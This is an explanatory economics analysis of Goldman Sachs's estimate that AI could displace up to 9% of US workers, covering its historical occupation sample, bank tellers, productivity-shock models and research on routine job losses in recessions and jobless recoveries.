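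Workers displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, according to *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When they started the new job, their loss of real earnings was also more than 3% larger. Over ten years, their real earnings grew 5 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers, and nearly 10 points less than those of people who had never lost a job.

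Mei and Rindels attribute much of the damage to workers moving into lower-level occupations. Many took jobs more routine than the ones they had lost, because the technology that eliminated their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable. A file clerk who became a cashier, for example, would have entered another occupation that technology was about to disrupt.

Losing the job in a recession widened the gap with other displaced workers by about three weeks of unemployment. It also raised the risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force by 5 percentage points each. This comparison is more informative about recessions than the 4% result, because the other displaced workers were also looking for jobs.

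Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings as other workers displaced by technology. They changed occupations more readily and more often moved into analytical work. People who retrained within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade, although those who sign up for retraining may differ from those who do not.

### Why 25% is an upper bound

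Goldman selected the 25 occupations because technology had greatly reduced demand for their workers, so a large average fall in employment was almost guaranteed. If a new technology reached 100 occupations of equal size and cut employment by 25% in 25 of them, without changing it in the rest, the average fall would be about 6%. A researcher who studied only the shrinking occupations would find a fall of 25%.

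Goldman recognises this and describes the sample as closer to an upper limit for the jobs that AI may affect most. The figure is therefore reasonable to use for a severe case, but not as a forecast for every occupation with a high exposure score.

Such a sample would leave out factory weavers, an example Bessen gives. In the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Cheaper cloth sold so well that mills needed more weavers, an example of the Jevons paradox.

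Growth in related occupations can also offset some of the losses. Bessen notes that desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers but increased the number of graphic designers, and that companies with automated phone systems hired more receptionists. Goldman's sample includes the job losses among typesetters and telephone operators but not the gains in these related occupations.

With only 25 occupations, a few extreme cases can also move the average. If Goldman gave every occupation equal weight, photo processors' fall of nearly 60% would account for about 2.4 points of the 25% average fall, and leaving them out would reduce that average to about 23.5%. Equal weighting would give photo processors as much influence as cashiers, who number in the millions.

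### Bank tellers and the choice of starting date

To measure a five-year fall, Goldman had to decide when each disruption began, which is easier for some occupations than for others. Bank tellers faced cash machines and then, decades later, mobile banking, and the result depends heavily on which technology Goldman treats as the start of the disruption.

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. The machines took over some of tellers' most common tasks, such as paying out cash and accepting deposits. Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks competed for customers by opening more of them, so the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

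By these figures, the extra branches would have limited the fall in the number of tellers in urban branches to about 7%, compared with 35% if banks had opened no new branches. Nationally, Bessen found no fall in teller jobs as cash machines spread. Tellers' work also shifted from handling cash towards selling financial products to customers they knew.

The long-run figures are even more favourable. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. In *In the money*, an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Rieley (2018) found that teller employment grew by 11.6% from 1997 to 2007. Employment of bookkeepers, also among Goldman's 25 occupations, grew by 6.4% over the same decade, even though accounting software had become widespread.

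Teller employment then fell sharply. In the commentary *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment company Vanguard, dates the change to around 2010, when mobile banking began to remove the need to visit a branch. The share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. Schickling also attributes the decline partly to a law passed in 2000 that made electronic signatures as valid as ink ones, so the technology was not the only cause.

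| Possible starting point | What happened to teller employment |
|---|---|
| First cash machines, 1970s | Roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010 |
| Cash machines become widespread, 1980s | Broadly stable from 1980 to 2010 |
| Faster installation of cash machines, mid-1990s | Rose 11.6% from 1997 to 2007 |
| Mobile banking, around 2010 | Fell from 502,700 in 2016 to 339,200 in 2025 |

The last row shows a fall of about 33% in nine years, or roughly 20% every five years. Tellers would fit Goldman's sample well if it dated the disruption from mobile banking, but they would show little or no loss if it dated the disruption from cash machines. The same problem arises for any occupation that survived one technology before a later one reduced its employment. Dating each disruption from when employment began to fall leaves out the years in which the technology did little harm.

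Forecasters also underestimated how fast teller jobs would decline once the decline had begun. In 2018, Rieley reported an official projection that the number of teller jobs would fall by 41,800 between 2016 and 2026. By 2025 it had fallen by 163,500, almost four times as much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further fall of 13% by 2035, as more customers bank online and video kiosks let one teller serve several branches.

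Tellers also show how an occupation can shrink without mass layoffs. The bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation, while total employment falls by about 4,500 a year. Banks could achieve that reduction by not replacing everyone who leaves. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, and employment by nearly 30%.

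Schickling thinks AI is still at a stage like that of the cash machine, automating some tasks but leaving most jobs in place. He expects larger disruption only if companies reorganise their work around AI. If he is right, several years of stable employment in an exposed occupation would be weak evidence of its long-term prospects.

### Overlap with the jobs now at risk from AI

Three of the 25 occupations also appear on Goldman Sachs's lists of jobs at high risk from AI. Proofreaders are on its August 2025 list, and telephone operators and bill collectors are among the jobs with the highest substitution risk in its April 2026 analysis. Data entry keyers, another of the 25, are in the top ten of Anthropic's ranking by observed use.

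Several others are closely related to jobs on the lists. File clerks and typists do some of the same work as administrative assistants, and bookkeepers prepare the records that accountants and auditors check. Insurance underwriters, like credit analysts, assess financial risk. For these jobs, AI would continue the long automation of office work, and the history of the 25 occupations is a reasonable guide to how quickly employers might cut jobs in a severe case.

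Even there, the comparison is imperfect because earlier software has already taken over much of the simplest work, as spell-checkers did for proofreaders, so AI would have to replace people at harder tasks. There are also fewer jobs left to lose than when the first wave began.

The match is much weaker for the rest of the sample. Longshoremen, meter readers and film projectionists do physical work that LLMs cannot do. Computer programmers and legal assistants are on Goldman's August list but have no close counterpart among the 25 occupations. Computer operators, despite the similar name, mostly ran and monitored machines and did not write software.

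The jobs on the August list also have a mixed recent history. Federal figures show that computer programming jobs fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, although part of the fall may reflect employers retitling similar work as software developer jobs. Customer service jobs grew by 32% over the same period, while companies were moving many routine enquiries to websites and automated phone menus.

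## How Goldman's statistical models reach 9% of workers

Goldman's 9% figure comes from two statistical models of what happened to jobs when technology raised productivity in the past. One covers the whole economy and the other compares industries. Briggs multiplied their results by the 15% productivity gain that Goldman expects from AI. Goldman did not use the 25 occupations in this calculation, though they show how badly a new technology can hurt the workers it affects most.

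### Separating technology from the business cycle

Productivity rises in a boom even when technology doesn't change. Two waiters in a café might serve 20 customers an hour on a quiet day and 30 on a busy one. That is a 50% rise in output per hour, but it lasts only as long as the café is busy. If the café buys an ordering app that lets the same two waiters serve 30 customers an hour whenever it is full, the gain can last. Because cafés hire in booms, an economist who attributed both gains to technology would wrongly conclude that better technology goes with more hiring.

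Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, separated the two by how long they last. He assumed that only technology can change labour productivity permanently, while anything else, such as a tax cut or a burst of consumer confidence, moves it only for a time. A model of this kind first predicts productivity and hours worked from their recent values. It then splits whatever it failed to predict into two kinds of shock:

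long-run change in productivity = a × technology shock + 0 × other shocks

long-run change in hours = b × technology shock + c × other shocks

Without the zero assumption, many different splits would fit the data equally well. A model with n variables needs n(n−1)/2 such restrictions, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), so a model with two variables needs one. Once the split is fixed, a researcher can trace what usually happened to hours or unemployment in the months after a technology shock.

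Goldman's whole-economy model estimates the same kind of response, although Zhao does not explain how the bank identified its technology shocks. When technology raised labour productivity by 1%, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3–0.4 percentage points at its peak, and the effect faded after about two years. Because many displaced workers are never counted as unemployed, Goldman also looked at job losses and hiring. Cumulative job losses rose by 0.5–0.6 points, and the hiring rate fell by about 0.2 points.

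### The industry model

For individual industries, Goldman used total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital cannot explain. It adjusted this measure for how intensively companies use their workers and machines:

adjusted productivity growth = output growth − growth in labour and capital − growth in how intensively companies use them

Suppose a printing company's output grows by 5% while its staff hours and machinery grow by 2%. Its ordinary total factor productivity rises by 3%. But if the company had a flood of orders, ran its presses longer each day and hurried its staff, this might account for 2 points of the gain, leaving only 1 point to count as technology.

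Nobody records how hard people work, so economists have to measure it indirectly. In *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006), Basu, Fernald and Kimball used changes in hours per worker. They reasoned that a company with too many orders will both lengthen the working week and speed up the work, so changes in hours indicate changes in effort.

| Effect of a 1% technology-driven productivity gain | Whole-economy model | Industry model |
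|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Up 0.3–0.4 points | Up 0.3–0.4 points |
| Cumulative job losses | Up 0.5–0.6 points | Up about 0.6 points |
| Hiring | Hiring rate down about 0.2 points | Job-finding rate down about 0.2 points |

The close agreement between the two models is reassuring because the industry model does not depend on deciding which productivity gains are permanent. It also uses more cases, since technology advances at different times in different industries. But both models draw on much the same economic history, so they are not fully independent. Comparing industries can also miss jobs that technology creates in other industries, such as when cheaper software helps a hospital expand.

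### From 1% to 15%

The headline figures are simple multiplication:

15 × 0.6 = 9% of workers displaced

15 × 0.2 = 3% further drag on employment from weaker hiring

The lower estimate of job losses, 0.5, gives 7.5%, which helps to explain the "up to" before 9% in the October note. Fifteen million workers is 9% of about 167 million, and 7.5% of the same total is 12.5 million. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* derives the 15 million from job losses of "about half a percentage point" per 1% gain, but that rate would give 12.5 million.

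By the same arithmetic, Goldman's earlier estimate of 6–7%, which it has since raised, implied 0.40–0.47 points per 1% gain. That is much closer to the effect on unemployment than to the effect on job losses, as one would expect from a method based on the number of unemployed people.

The 9% refers to workers who leave their jobs, most of whom Goldman expects to find other jobs. The 3% refers to about five million hires that do not happen over a decade, or 500,000 a year, which is a small fraction of normal job creation. The two figures therefore do not add up to a 12% fall in employment.

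### Why the speed of the transition matters

Unemployment at any moment depends on how many people lose their jobs each year and how long they take to find new ones:

extra unemployed people = workers displaced per year × average years of searching

If AI displaces 1.5 million workers a year and each searches for six months, about 750,000 extra people are unemployed at any one time, or 0.45% of 167 million workers. If each searches for a full year, the figure is 0.9%. This is why Briggs can expect 15 million displacements and still forecast that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point. PYMNTS reported in June that his forecast also assumes most of these workers find a job within a year.

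The table applies this formula and Goldman's unemployment estimate to transitions of different lengths. It assumes that the gains arrive evenly and leaves out any effect that carries over from one year to the next.

| Length of transition | Productivity gain per year | Workers displaced per year | Rise in unemployment, using 0.3–0.4 points per 1% | Rise if every displaced worker searches for a year |
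|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.5% | 1.5 million | 0.45–0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 years | 3% | 3 million | 0.9–1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 3 years | 5% | 5 million | 1.5–2 points | 3 points |

Some of each year's effect probably carries over into the next, because the effect takes about two years to fade. If half carried over, unemployment in the ten-year case would rise by about 0.7–0.9 percentage points.

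Goldman's own scenarios are similar, though they predate the 9% estimate. In *AI's Impact on Employment* (2025), a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded that July, Briggs said that a transition of 10–15 years would add about half a percentage point to unemployment, and one of 1–3 years would add 2–2.5 points. He called the faster transition "a pretty big macroeconomic shock" that would significantly affect spending and output. *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the bank's January analysis, gives three cases. In the central case, unemployment rises by just over half a point. It rises by about 1.2 points if either adoption is faster or AI displaces more workers than past technologies did, and by 2.4 points, or about four million people, if both happen.

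Longer job searches would raise unemployment less than a faster transition would. Lichtenberg reports that workers aged 35 and over who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work. Even if every displaced worker took that much longer, only about 145,000 more people would be unemployed at any one time in the ten-year case, less than 0.1% of the workforce. Halving the length of the transition would double the number of people searching.

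Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, also found the annual pace plausible. He said in March that the economy could lose one or two million jobs a year, "maybe more", according to Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Perspectives on Macroeconomic Shifts* (2026). Like Briggs, he did not expect a job apocalypse.

### A larger effect when unemployment is rising

The ten-year forecast assumes fairly steady progress, but Goldman's industry model suggests that productivity gains raise unemployment more when overall unemployment is rising. In those periods, a 1% productivity gain raised unemployment by an extra 0.1–0.2 percentage points, for a total of roughly 0.4–0.6 points.

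At the ten-year pace of 1.5% productivity gains a year, AI would raise unemployment by 0.6–0.9 points in a recession year, compared with 0.45–0.6 in a normal one. That difference alone would not turn a manageable transition into a crisis. The increase would be much larger if companies also brought forward automation they had planned for later. Three years of productivity gains in a single recession year would raise unemployment by about 1.8–2.7 points, on top of the recession's other effects.

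Briggs described this second danger on the Goldman Sachs podcast in July 2025, saying that companies looking to cut costs in a slowdown often target routine occupations they expect to automate within several years anyway.

The extra 0.1–0.2 points measure the effect of a given amount of new technology, not how much technology companies adopt, so they are not evidence that companies automate faster in downturns. The same machine could cause more unemployment in a weak economy because the people it replaces have fewer vacancies to apply for. The result therefore supports Goldman's view that displacement hurts more in a downturn, and it is consistent with the larger losses in the 25 occupations when national unemployment rose.

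### The 15% assumption

The 9% estimate is proportional to the assumed productivity gain. Each percentage point of gain corresponds to about one million displaced workers, so a gain of 5% would displace up to 3% of workers and a gain of 20% up to 12%.

Goldman's forecasts of AI's economic effects rely partly on the same kind of task scores it uses to rank occupations. In 2023, Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani used broad task exposure to estimate that AI would raise annual global output by 7% over ten years, according to *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a research review. If companies adopt AI for fewer tasks than the scores suggest, both the productivity gain and displacement will probably be smaller.

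Another, much more cautious forecast in the review puts the share of US output affected by AI at about 10% in the short run and 15% over two decades, with average labour-cost savings of 25% that could later reach 40%. Multiplying these figures gives a saving of at most 2.5% of output at first and 6% later. By Goldman's method, a 6% productivity gain would displace up to 3.6% of workers.

Recent data give the 15% forecast some support. The economist Eric Basmajian grouped information, professional services and finance, the three American industries that use AI most heavily. Their output per worker has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%.

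The three industries produce about a quarter of private output, so their extra 2.8 points add roughly 0.7 points a year to productivity growth across the private sector. A 15% gain over ten years requires about twice that. Some of the acceleration may also be unrelated to AI. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* found that it began in 2022, as interest rates rose, and is barely visible in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. Companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic could raise output per worker by laying some of them off.

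### Scaling up small changes

Goldman estimated the effect of a 1% gain and multiplied it by 15, which is reasonable only if each percentage point of gain displaces the same number of workers.

AI might displace more workers than Goldman's models estimate. An insurer that automates a few tasks can move its clerks to other work, but it may run out of such work once software handles most claims. AI might also displace fewer workers, because it could take over the jobs that are easiest to automate first and leave the harder ones. Large productivity gains also make people richer, and they may spend the money on services that need workers. Past data cover much smaller gains, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

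Multiplication can also count the same person more than once. A bookkeeper who loses one job to AI in the second year and another in the seventh counts as two displacements, so 15 million displacements could affect fewer than 15 million people.

### The dispute over technology shocks

Goldman's finding that technology temporarily raises unemployment depends on correctly identifying technology shocks, which economists have argued about since the 1990s. Galí found that hours worked fell persistently after a positive technology shock in the United States and in most of the other large economies he studied. This conflicted with the standard "real business cycle" theory, which predicted that people would work more when technology made them more productive. The economist Karl Whelan explains that the question became an important test between that theory and Keynesian models, in which demand limits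 output in the short run.

A bakery shows how hours can fall in a Keynesian model. Its staff bake 100 loaves in ten hours, and a new oven lets them bake 110 in the same time. If the bakery keeps its prices the same and still sells 100 loaves, it needs only about nine hours of work. Later it may cut its prices, sell more bread and need the tenth hour again. This would fit Goldman's finding that the rise in unemployment fades after about two years.

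Christiano and colleagues later got the opposite result: hours rose after a technology shock. *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) traces this "hours debate" to Galí's paper and their work. Much of the difference arose because Galí's main model used the change in hours from one quarter to the next, while Christiano and colleagues used the level of hours per person. Slow trends in how much people work, caused by things like an ageing population, can affect the two versions differently.

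The case for a fall in hours is still fairly strong. Francis and Ramey (2005), in *Is the technology-driven real business cycle hypothesis dead?*, tested whether Galí's shocks could plausibly be technology and found that events such as oil shocks and military build-ups did not predict them. Basu, Fernald and Kimball used their adjusted productivity measure instead of Galí's assumption about permanent effects and also found that hours fell at first. Wen, in a comment on Galí's paper, accepted the fall but argued that standard theory could explain it without Keynesian assumptions. This objection concerns the cause of the fall, so it does not weaken Goldman's estimate.

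*Large SVARs* (2025) challenges Goldman's estimate for unemployment more directly, finding that a technology shock leads to a sustained fall in unemployment. Its model identifies shocks largely by assuming which direction variables move at first. If the result is right, Goldman's estimate has the wrong sign, though technology could still displace many workers while creating even more jobs.

Models that rely on permanent effects are also imprecise in small samples, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* notes. A few decades of data contain only a handful of business cycles, so it is hard to tell a permanent change from one that lasts eight years. A recession can also raise productivity permanently without new technology. According to Lichtenberg, Mericle and Mei wrote in 2025 that companies use recessions to lay off "workers in less productive areas". If those jobs never return, average productivity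 stays higher, and a model like Galí's could misclassify ordinary restructuring as job losses caused by technology.

In an earlier version of his paper, Galí (1996) found that the fluctuations he attributed to technology were largely unrelated to the main postwar recessions. This is consistent with Briggs, who argues that downturns make technological displacement worse, not that technology causes downturns. But the finding suggests that past automation was a minor part of most recessions, and that AI would need to be unusually disruptive to make the next one much worse.

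### Whether AI resembles earlier technology

Even a perfect estimate of past displacement would give the wrong forecast if AI displaced more or fewer workers for each percentage point of productivity growth than earlier technologies did. Briggs acknowledged this in July 2025. He considers the electrification of American factories in the early 1900s the best comparison, followed by computers and the internet. With so few examples, he said, economists must be "fairly humble" about extrapolating. His analysis also left out artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. He thought AGI would probably make it possible to replace many more workers.

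On the 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, Neil Thompson said that one reason to worry more about AI than about earlier machines is that it processes information more like people do. But he said a spreadsheet does a narrow job almost perfectly, so a company can build it into a process and forget about it. AI can attempt far more tasks but makes more mistakes, so he sees it as better suited to helping workers than to running part of a business unattended. He also pointed out that companies have automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that seemed suitable for computers in the 1980s.

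The estimate also depends on the balance between substitution and augmentation. Goldman's 0.6 is an average over past technologies, and nobody yet knows whether AI will replace workers more or less often than those technologies did.

### Acemoglu's lower figure

Acemoglu estimates that less than 2–4% of jobs will be lost within five years, after subtracting the jobs that AI helps to create. Goldman's 9% counts everyone displaced over about ten years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

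Halving Goldman's 9% to compare the estimates over the same five years gives 4.5% of workers. If new jobs replaced half of those lost in that time, the net loss would be about 2.25%, within the range Acemoglu mentioned. If they replaced all of them, the net loss would be zero, as Briggs expects in the long run. Acemoglu is therefore more pessimistic than Briggs about whether enough new jobs will appear. He said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that merely repeating the record since the 1970s, but with office jobs disappearing, would produce losses of the size he expects. Over 10–15 years, he expects larger losses if companies keep investing mainly in replacing workers.

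Neither figure shows which occupations would lose the jobs. Goldman's 9% could mean that every occupation loses about one worker in eleven, or that occupations employing a quarter of the workforce lose more than a third of their jobs and the others lose none. The industry model does not identify the occupations either, because one industry employs many kinds of workers. An insurance company, for example, has clerks, programmers and lawyers. Even if AI displaced all of the eight or nine million customer service and back-office workers whom Acemoglu considers most vulnerable, they would make up at most 60% of Goldman's 15 million, and the rest would have to come from other kinds of work.

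## Routine employment in the 2001 and 2008 recessions

In past recessions, job losses fell overwhelmingly on routine occupations. On Goldman's chart, the routine share of US employment holds steady while the economy grows and drops when the economy shrinks. Lichtenberg describes drops in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and says the share never returned to its earlier level.

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had found much the same pattern more than a decade earlier. They connected it to jobless recoveries, in which output grows again after a recession but employment does not. They also reported the size of the losses in each recession.

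### A falling share and a falling number of jobs

The routine share of employment can fall without anyone losing a routine job. Suppose that in a town of 200 adults, 60 have routine jobs and 60 have other jobs. If a new hospital hires 30 of the remaining adults as nurses, the routine share falls from 50% to 40%. If a factory instead lays off 20 machine operators, the share also falls to 40%.

| | Routine jobs | Other jobs | Adults | Routine share of employment | Routine jobs per 100 adults |
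|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 | 200 | 50% | 30 |
| Hospital opens | 60 | 90 | 200 | 40% | 30 |
| Factory lays off workers | 40 | 60 | 200 | 40% | 20 |
| Town grows, with no new jobs | 60 | 60 | 240 | 50% | 25 |

Goldman's chart shows routine jobs as a share of all employment, which can fall because factories cut routine jobs or because hospitals add nonroutine ones. Jaimovich and Siu mostly use routine jobs per adult, which doesn't fall when hospitals add nonroutine jobs, but does fall when the adult population grows faster than the number of routine jobs.

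Routine work has declined in the United States, both in number of jobs and relative to the working-age population. *Jobless Recoveries* (Siu and Jaimovich, 2015) reports that production occupations lost about two million workers in 30 years, a fall of 20%, while the working-age population grew by about 40%. Office and administrative jobs fell by 10% in 20 years, while the working-age population grew by 25%. Relative to population, these are falls of about 43% and 28%. The journalist Josh Zumbrun, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, summarized their research as showing that all job growth from 2001 onwards came from non-routine work.

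Routine jobs' share of employment can fall only slightly even when many of those jobs are lost. If routine jobs make up 50% of employment and 12% of them disappear while the number of other jobs stays the same, the routine share falls to about 47%.

The choice of measure also matters for the early 1980s. In Goldman's analysis, the routine share of employment dropped and stayed down, but Jaimovich and Siu find that routine jobs per adult recovered after the 1982 recession. Both findings can be right because non-routine employment kept growing throughout.

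The recovery also hid a change within routine work. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) finds that routine manual jobs per adult fell in the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82 and did not recover, while routine cognitive jobs grew through the 1980s. New office and sales jobs made up for the lost factory jobs, though they often went to different people.

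### How much of the loss came in recessions

In *The Trend is the Cycle*, Jaimovich and Siu (2012) used data from July 1967 to December 2011 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They sorted occupations into the same four kinds of work as Autor and colleagues. Their routine cognitive group covers sales, office and administrative jobs, and the routine manual group covers blue-collar jobs, including building trades such as cement masonry. The groups are broad, so a shop assistant who spends the day persuading customers counts as routine. By this classification, routine jobs fell from 58% of employment in 1981 to 44% in 2011.

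Routine jobs per adult peaked in 1990 and had fallen by about 24% by the end of 2011. Jaimovich and Siu found that 92% of the fall happened in recessions or within six months of one, although those months make up about a quarter of the period. In 2015, using data to 2013, they put the share at nearly 90%.

They also calculated that routine occupations accounted for 87% of all job loss in the 1990–91 recession, 89% in 2001 and 93% in 2007–09, although these jobs were only about half of employment.

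Recessions hit routine workers just as disproportionately before computers reached most offices. Routine occupations accounted for 97% of job losses in the recessions that ended in 1970 and 1975. In 1981–82 they accounted for more than 100%, because non-routine employment grew. Routine jobs came back after these earlier recessions, but after 1990 they did not.

### The 2001 and 2008 recessions compared

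The table combines the official recession dates with Jaimovich and Siu's results from 2012 and 2015. Routine jobs and total employment are both measured per adult.

| | 1990–91 | 2001 | 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the recession | 8 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fall in routine jobs by the end of the recession | 3.5% | 4.5% | 12% |
| Further fall in the next two years | 1.8% | 3% | 2.5% |
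| Time after the recession until output regained half its loss | 9 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| Time after the recession until total employment began to rise | 18 months | 23 months | 23 months |
| Time until total employment was back to its level at the end of the recession | 31 months | 55 months | Not by December 2014 |

The 2001 recession was short and mild. Output regained half its loss within three months, but total employment kept falling for almost two years. About 40% of the routine jobs lost in this episode disappeared after the recession officially ended, when the economy was already growing again. This complicates Briggs's description of the routine share as stable in expansions.

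The 2008 recession lasted more than twice as long as the 2001 recession and eliminated about twice as many routine jobs. More than four-fifths of those losses came before the recession officially ended. Employment then recovered so slowly that 59.2% of adults had a job in December 2014, compared with 59.4% when the recession ended and about 63% before it began.

Routine employment slumped in both recessions, while non-routine employment was roughly flat after the 2001 recession and fell only mildly in 2007–09.

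Both halves of routine work shrank in both episodes, and neither recovered. Cortes and colleagues' figures show how the losses divided around the 2008 recession:

| Jobs per 100 people aged 16–75 | January 2007 | December 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | 14.9 | 12.2 | −19% |
| Routine cognitive | 17.1 | 14.8 | −13% |
| All routine | 32.0 | 27.0 | −16% |

Manual jobs fell faster, but routine cognitive jobs (office and sales work) still accounted for about 44% of the total loss. This was a sharp acceleration for routine cognitive jobs, which had fallen by only about 6% between their 1990s peak and January 2007, a period that includes the whole 2001 recession and the recovery from it.

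The two recessions also hit different industries. In 2001 the losses centred on manufacturing, which put machine operators and assemblers at more risk than most clerks, while construction held up fairly well. In 2007–09 manufacturing and construction both shrank sharply.

The 19% fall in manual jobs includes losses in construction, because Cortes and colleagues count construction occupations as routine manual. The figure covers both bricklayers who lost work when the housing market collapsed and machine operators whose employers bought robots. The drop in the 2008 recession was therefore larger than the drop in 2001 partly for reasons unrelated to technology.

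### Where 1990–91 and 2020 fit

Lichtenberg does not list the 1990–91 recession among the steps on Goldman's chart, but it is part of the pattern that Jaimovich and Siu describe. Total employment kept falling for a year and a half after the recession ended, in the first of the three jobless recoveries. Routine jobs then rebounded slightly and stayed level until 2001.

The routine job losses of the early 1990s were small, so they may be hard to see on a chart of employment shares. Even if other employment had not changed, losing 5% of routine jobs would have lowered the routine share by little more than one percentage point. But routine cognitive employment, which is mostly desk work, stopped growing and began to decline in that period.

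The routine share dropped again in 2020 and stayed lower, as it had in 2001 and 2008. Unlike the earlier recessions, the 2020 recession lasted only two months, and employment began to rise as soon as it ended, so there was no jobless recovery.

The 2020 recession also had an unusual cause. The pandemic closed shops and factories, while many managers and professionals could work from home. Jaimovich and Siu's classification counts shop assistants as routine workers, so the routine share would probably have fallen in 2020 even without new automation. Some employers may have automated afterwards, but the fall itself is weak evidence that they did.

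### Recoveries with the old pattern of rehiring

To test whether routine jobs could explain the jobless recoveries, Jaimovich and Siu calculated what would have happened if those jobs had recovered as they had after earlier recessions. For each of the three recessions since 1990, they kept the actual fall in routine employment but replaced its path in the following months with the average path after the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982. They left non-routine employment unchanged.

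After those earlier recessions, total employment began to rise within two to six months. If routine jobs had recovered in the later recessions as they did then, the jobless recoveries would largely have disappeared. Jaimovich and Siu (2020) therefore conclude in their journal article, *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, that the lack of recovery in routine occupations can account for the lack of recovery in total employment.

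The calculation shows which jobs failed to return, but not why. Employment may have recovered faster in 1975 and 1982 partly because demand grew faster, which would have helped routine workers whatever technology their employers used. The calculation also assumes that the number of non-routine jobs would have been the same even if routine jobs had returned. If factories had rehired more machine operators after 2009, fewer operators might have taken jobs as cleaners or care workers.

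### Fewer people entering routine jobs

Cortes and colleagues used data from the same household survey for 1976 to 2012 to find out whether routine work declined because more people left it or because fewer entered. Survey staff interview people at each address for four months in a row, so the researchers could match about 70% of households from one month to the next and see who had changed status.

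They sorted people by whether they were working, unemployed or out of the labour force, and by the kind of work they did or had last done. For each group, they calculated the proportion who moved to each other group in a month. The number of routine workers then follows from simple bookkeeping:

routine workers next month = routine workers now − leavers + joiners

The number of people who leave routine jobs each month is the number who could leave multiplied by the share who do, and the number who join is calculated the same way. If 1,000 former clerks are unemployed and 16% of them return to routine office work in a month, 160 people join. If the rate falls to 8%, 80 join, even if companies lay off no more clerks than before.

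The researchers then recalculated routine employment with some of these rates held at their levels from before routine jobs began to decline. They used rates from the late 1970s and the 1980 recession for manual jobs, and from the 1980s for office and sales jobs. The less routine employment falls in this recalculation, the more of the actual decline the changes in those rates explain.

| Rate kept at its earlier level | Decline avoided by January 2007 | Decline avoided by December 2012 |
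|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labour force into routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| From routine jobs to outside the labour force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

Changes in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed explained essentially none of the long-run decline in routine employment. By 2012, almost all of the explained part came from fewer people entering routine jobs. Just over a third of the decline remains unexplained, and some of that may come from workers who moved directly between jobs. A 1994 survey change makes those moves hard to compare over time, so Cortes and colleagues left them out of this calculation.

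In the late 1970s, about 23% of unemployed routine manual workers returned to routine manual work in a given month. The rate was only 1.6 percentage points lower in the expansion after the 2001 recession, but it fell to about 14% after the 2008 recession.

The share of unemployed office and sales workers who returned to routine office or sales work each month fell from about 16% in the 1980s to 8% after 2009, the same researchers reported in a VoxEU article. If those rates held every month and nobody left unemployment in any other way, 64% would have returned to such work within six months in the earlier period, but only 39% after 2009. For unemployed workers from non-routine occupations, the monthly rate of return to their old kind of work fell by only about three percentage points.

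Before 2007, the main change for office and sales jobs was that more people left them and stopped looking for work. This explained about 14% of the decline up to that point, while hiring of unemployed people explained almost none of it. That hiring collapsed in the 2008 recession.

Young people account for much of the fall in entry into routine jobs, and workers aged 16–34 had the largest drop in the likelihood of moving into them. An ageing population and rising education explain at most 30% of the decline in routine manual jobs and less than 10% of the decline in routine cognitive jobs. Most of the decline came from people who would have found routine work in earlier decades but no longer did.

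Before the 2008 recession, unemployed manual workers increasingly moved into office and sales jobs, which were also disappearing, or into low-paid service work such as food preparation. Unemployed office and sales workers became more likely to move up into jobs such as manager or financial analyst, and this continued after 2009.

### Recession losses and weak hiring

These results seem to contradict the claim that routine jobs disappear in recessions. Cortes and colleagues, who include Jaimovich and Siu, write that expansions determine the long-run path of routine employment because recessions are too short to do so.

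The two findings are consistent when recent recessions are compared with earlier ones. Suppose a region loses 100 routine jobs in every recession. In the 1970s, its employers refilled all 100 in the following expansion, whereas in the 2000s they refilled none. A chart would show all the job losses since 2000 happening during recessions. But the region lost 100 jobs in the 1970s recession too, so the two periods differ only in how much employers hired afterwards.

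It is harder to explain the contrast with Goldman's 25 occupations, where rising separations usually contributed more than falling hiring. Different definitions explain part of it. A typist who becomes a file clerk has left one of Goldman's occupations, but in Cortes and colleagues' data she is still in routine cognitive work and doesn't count as a leaver.

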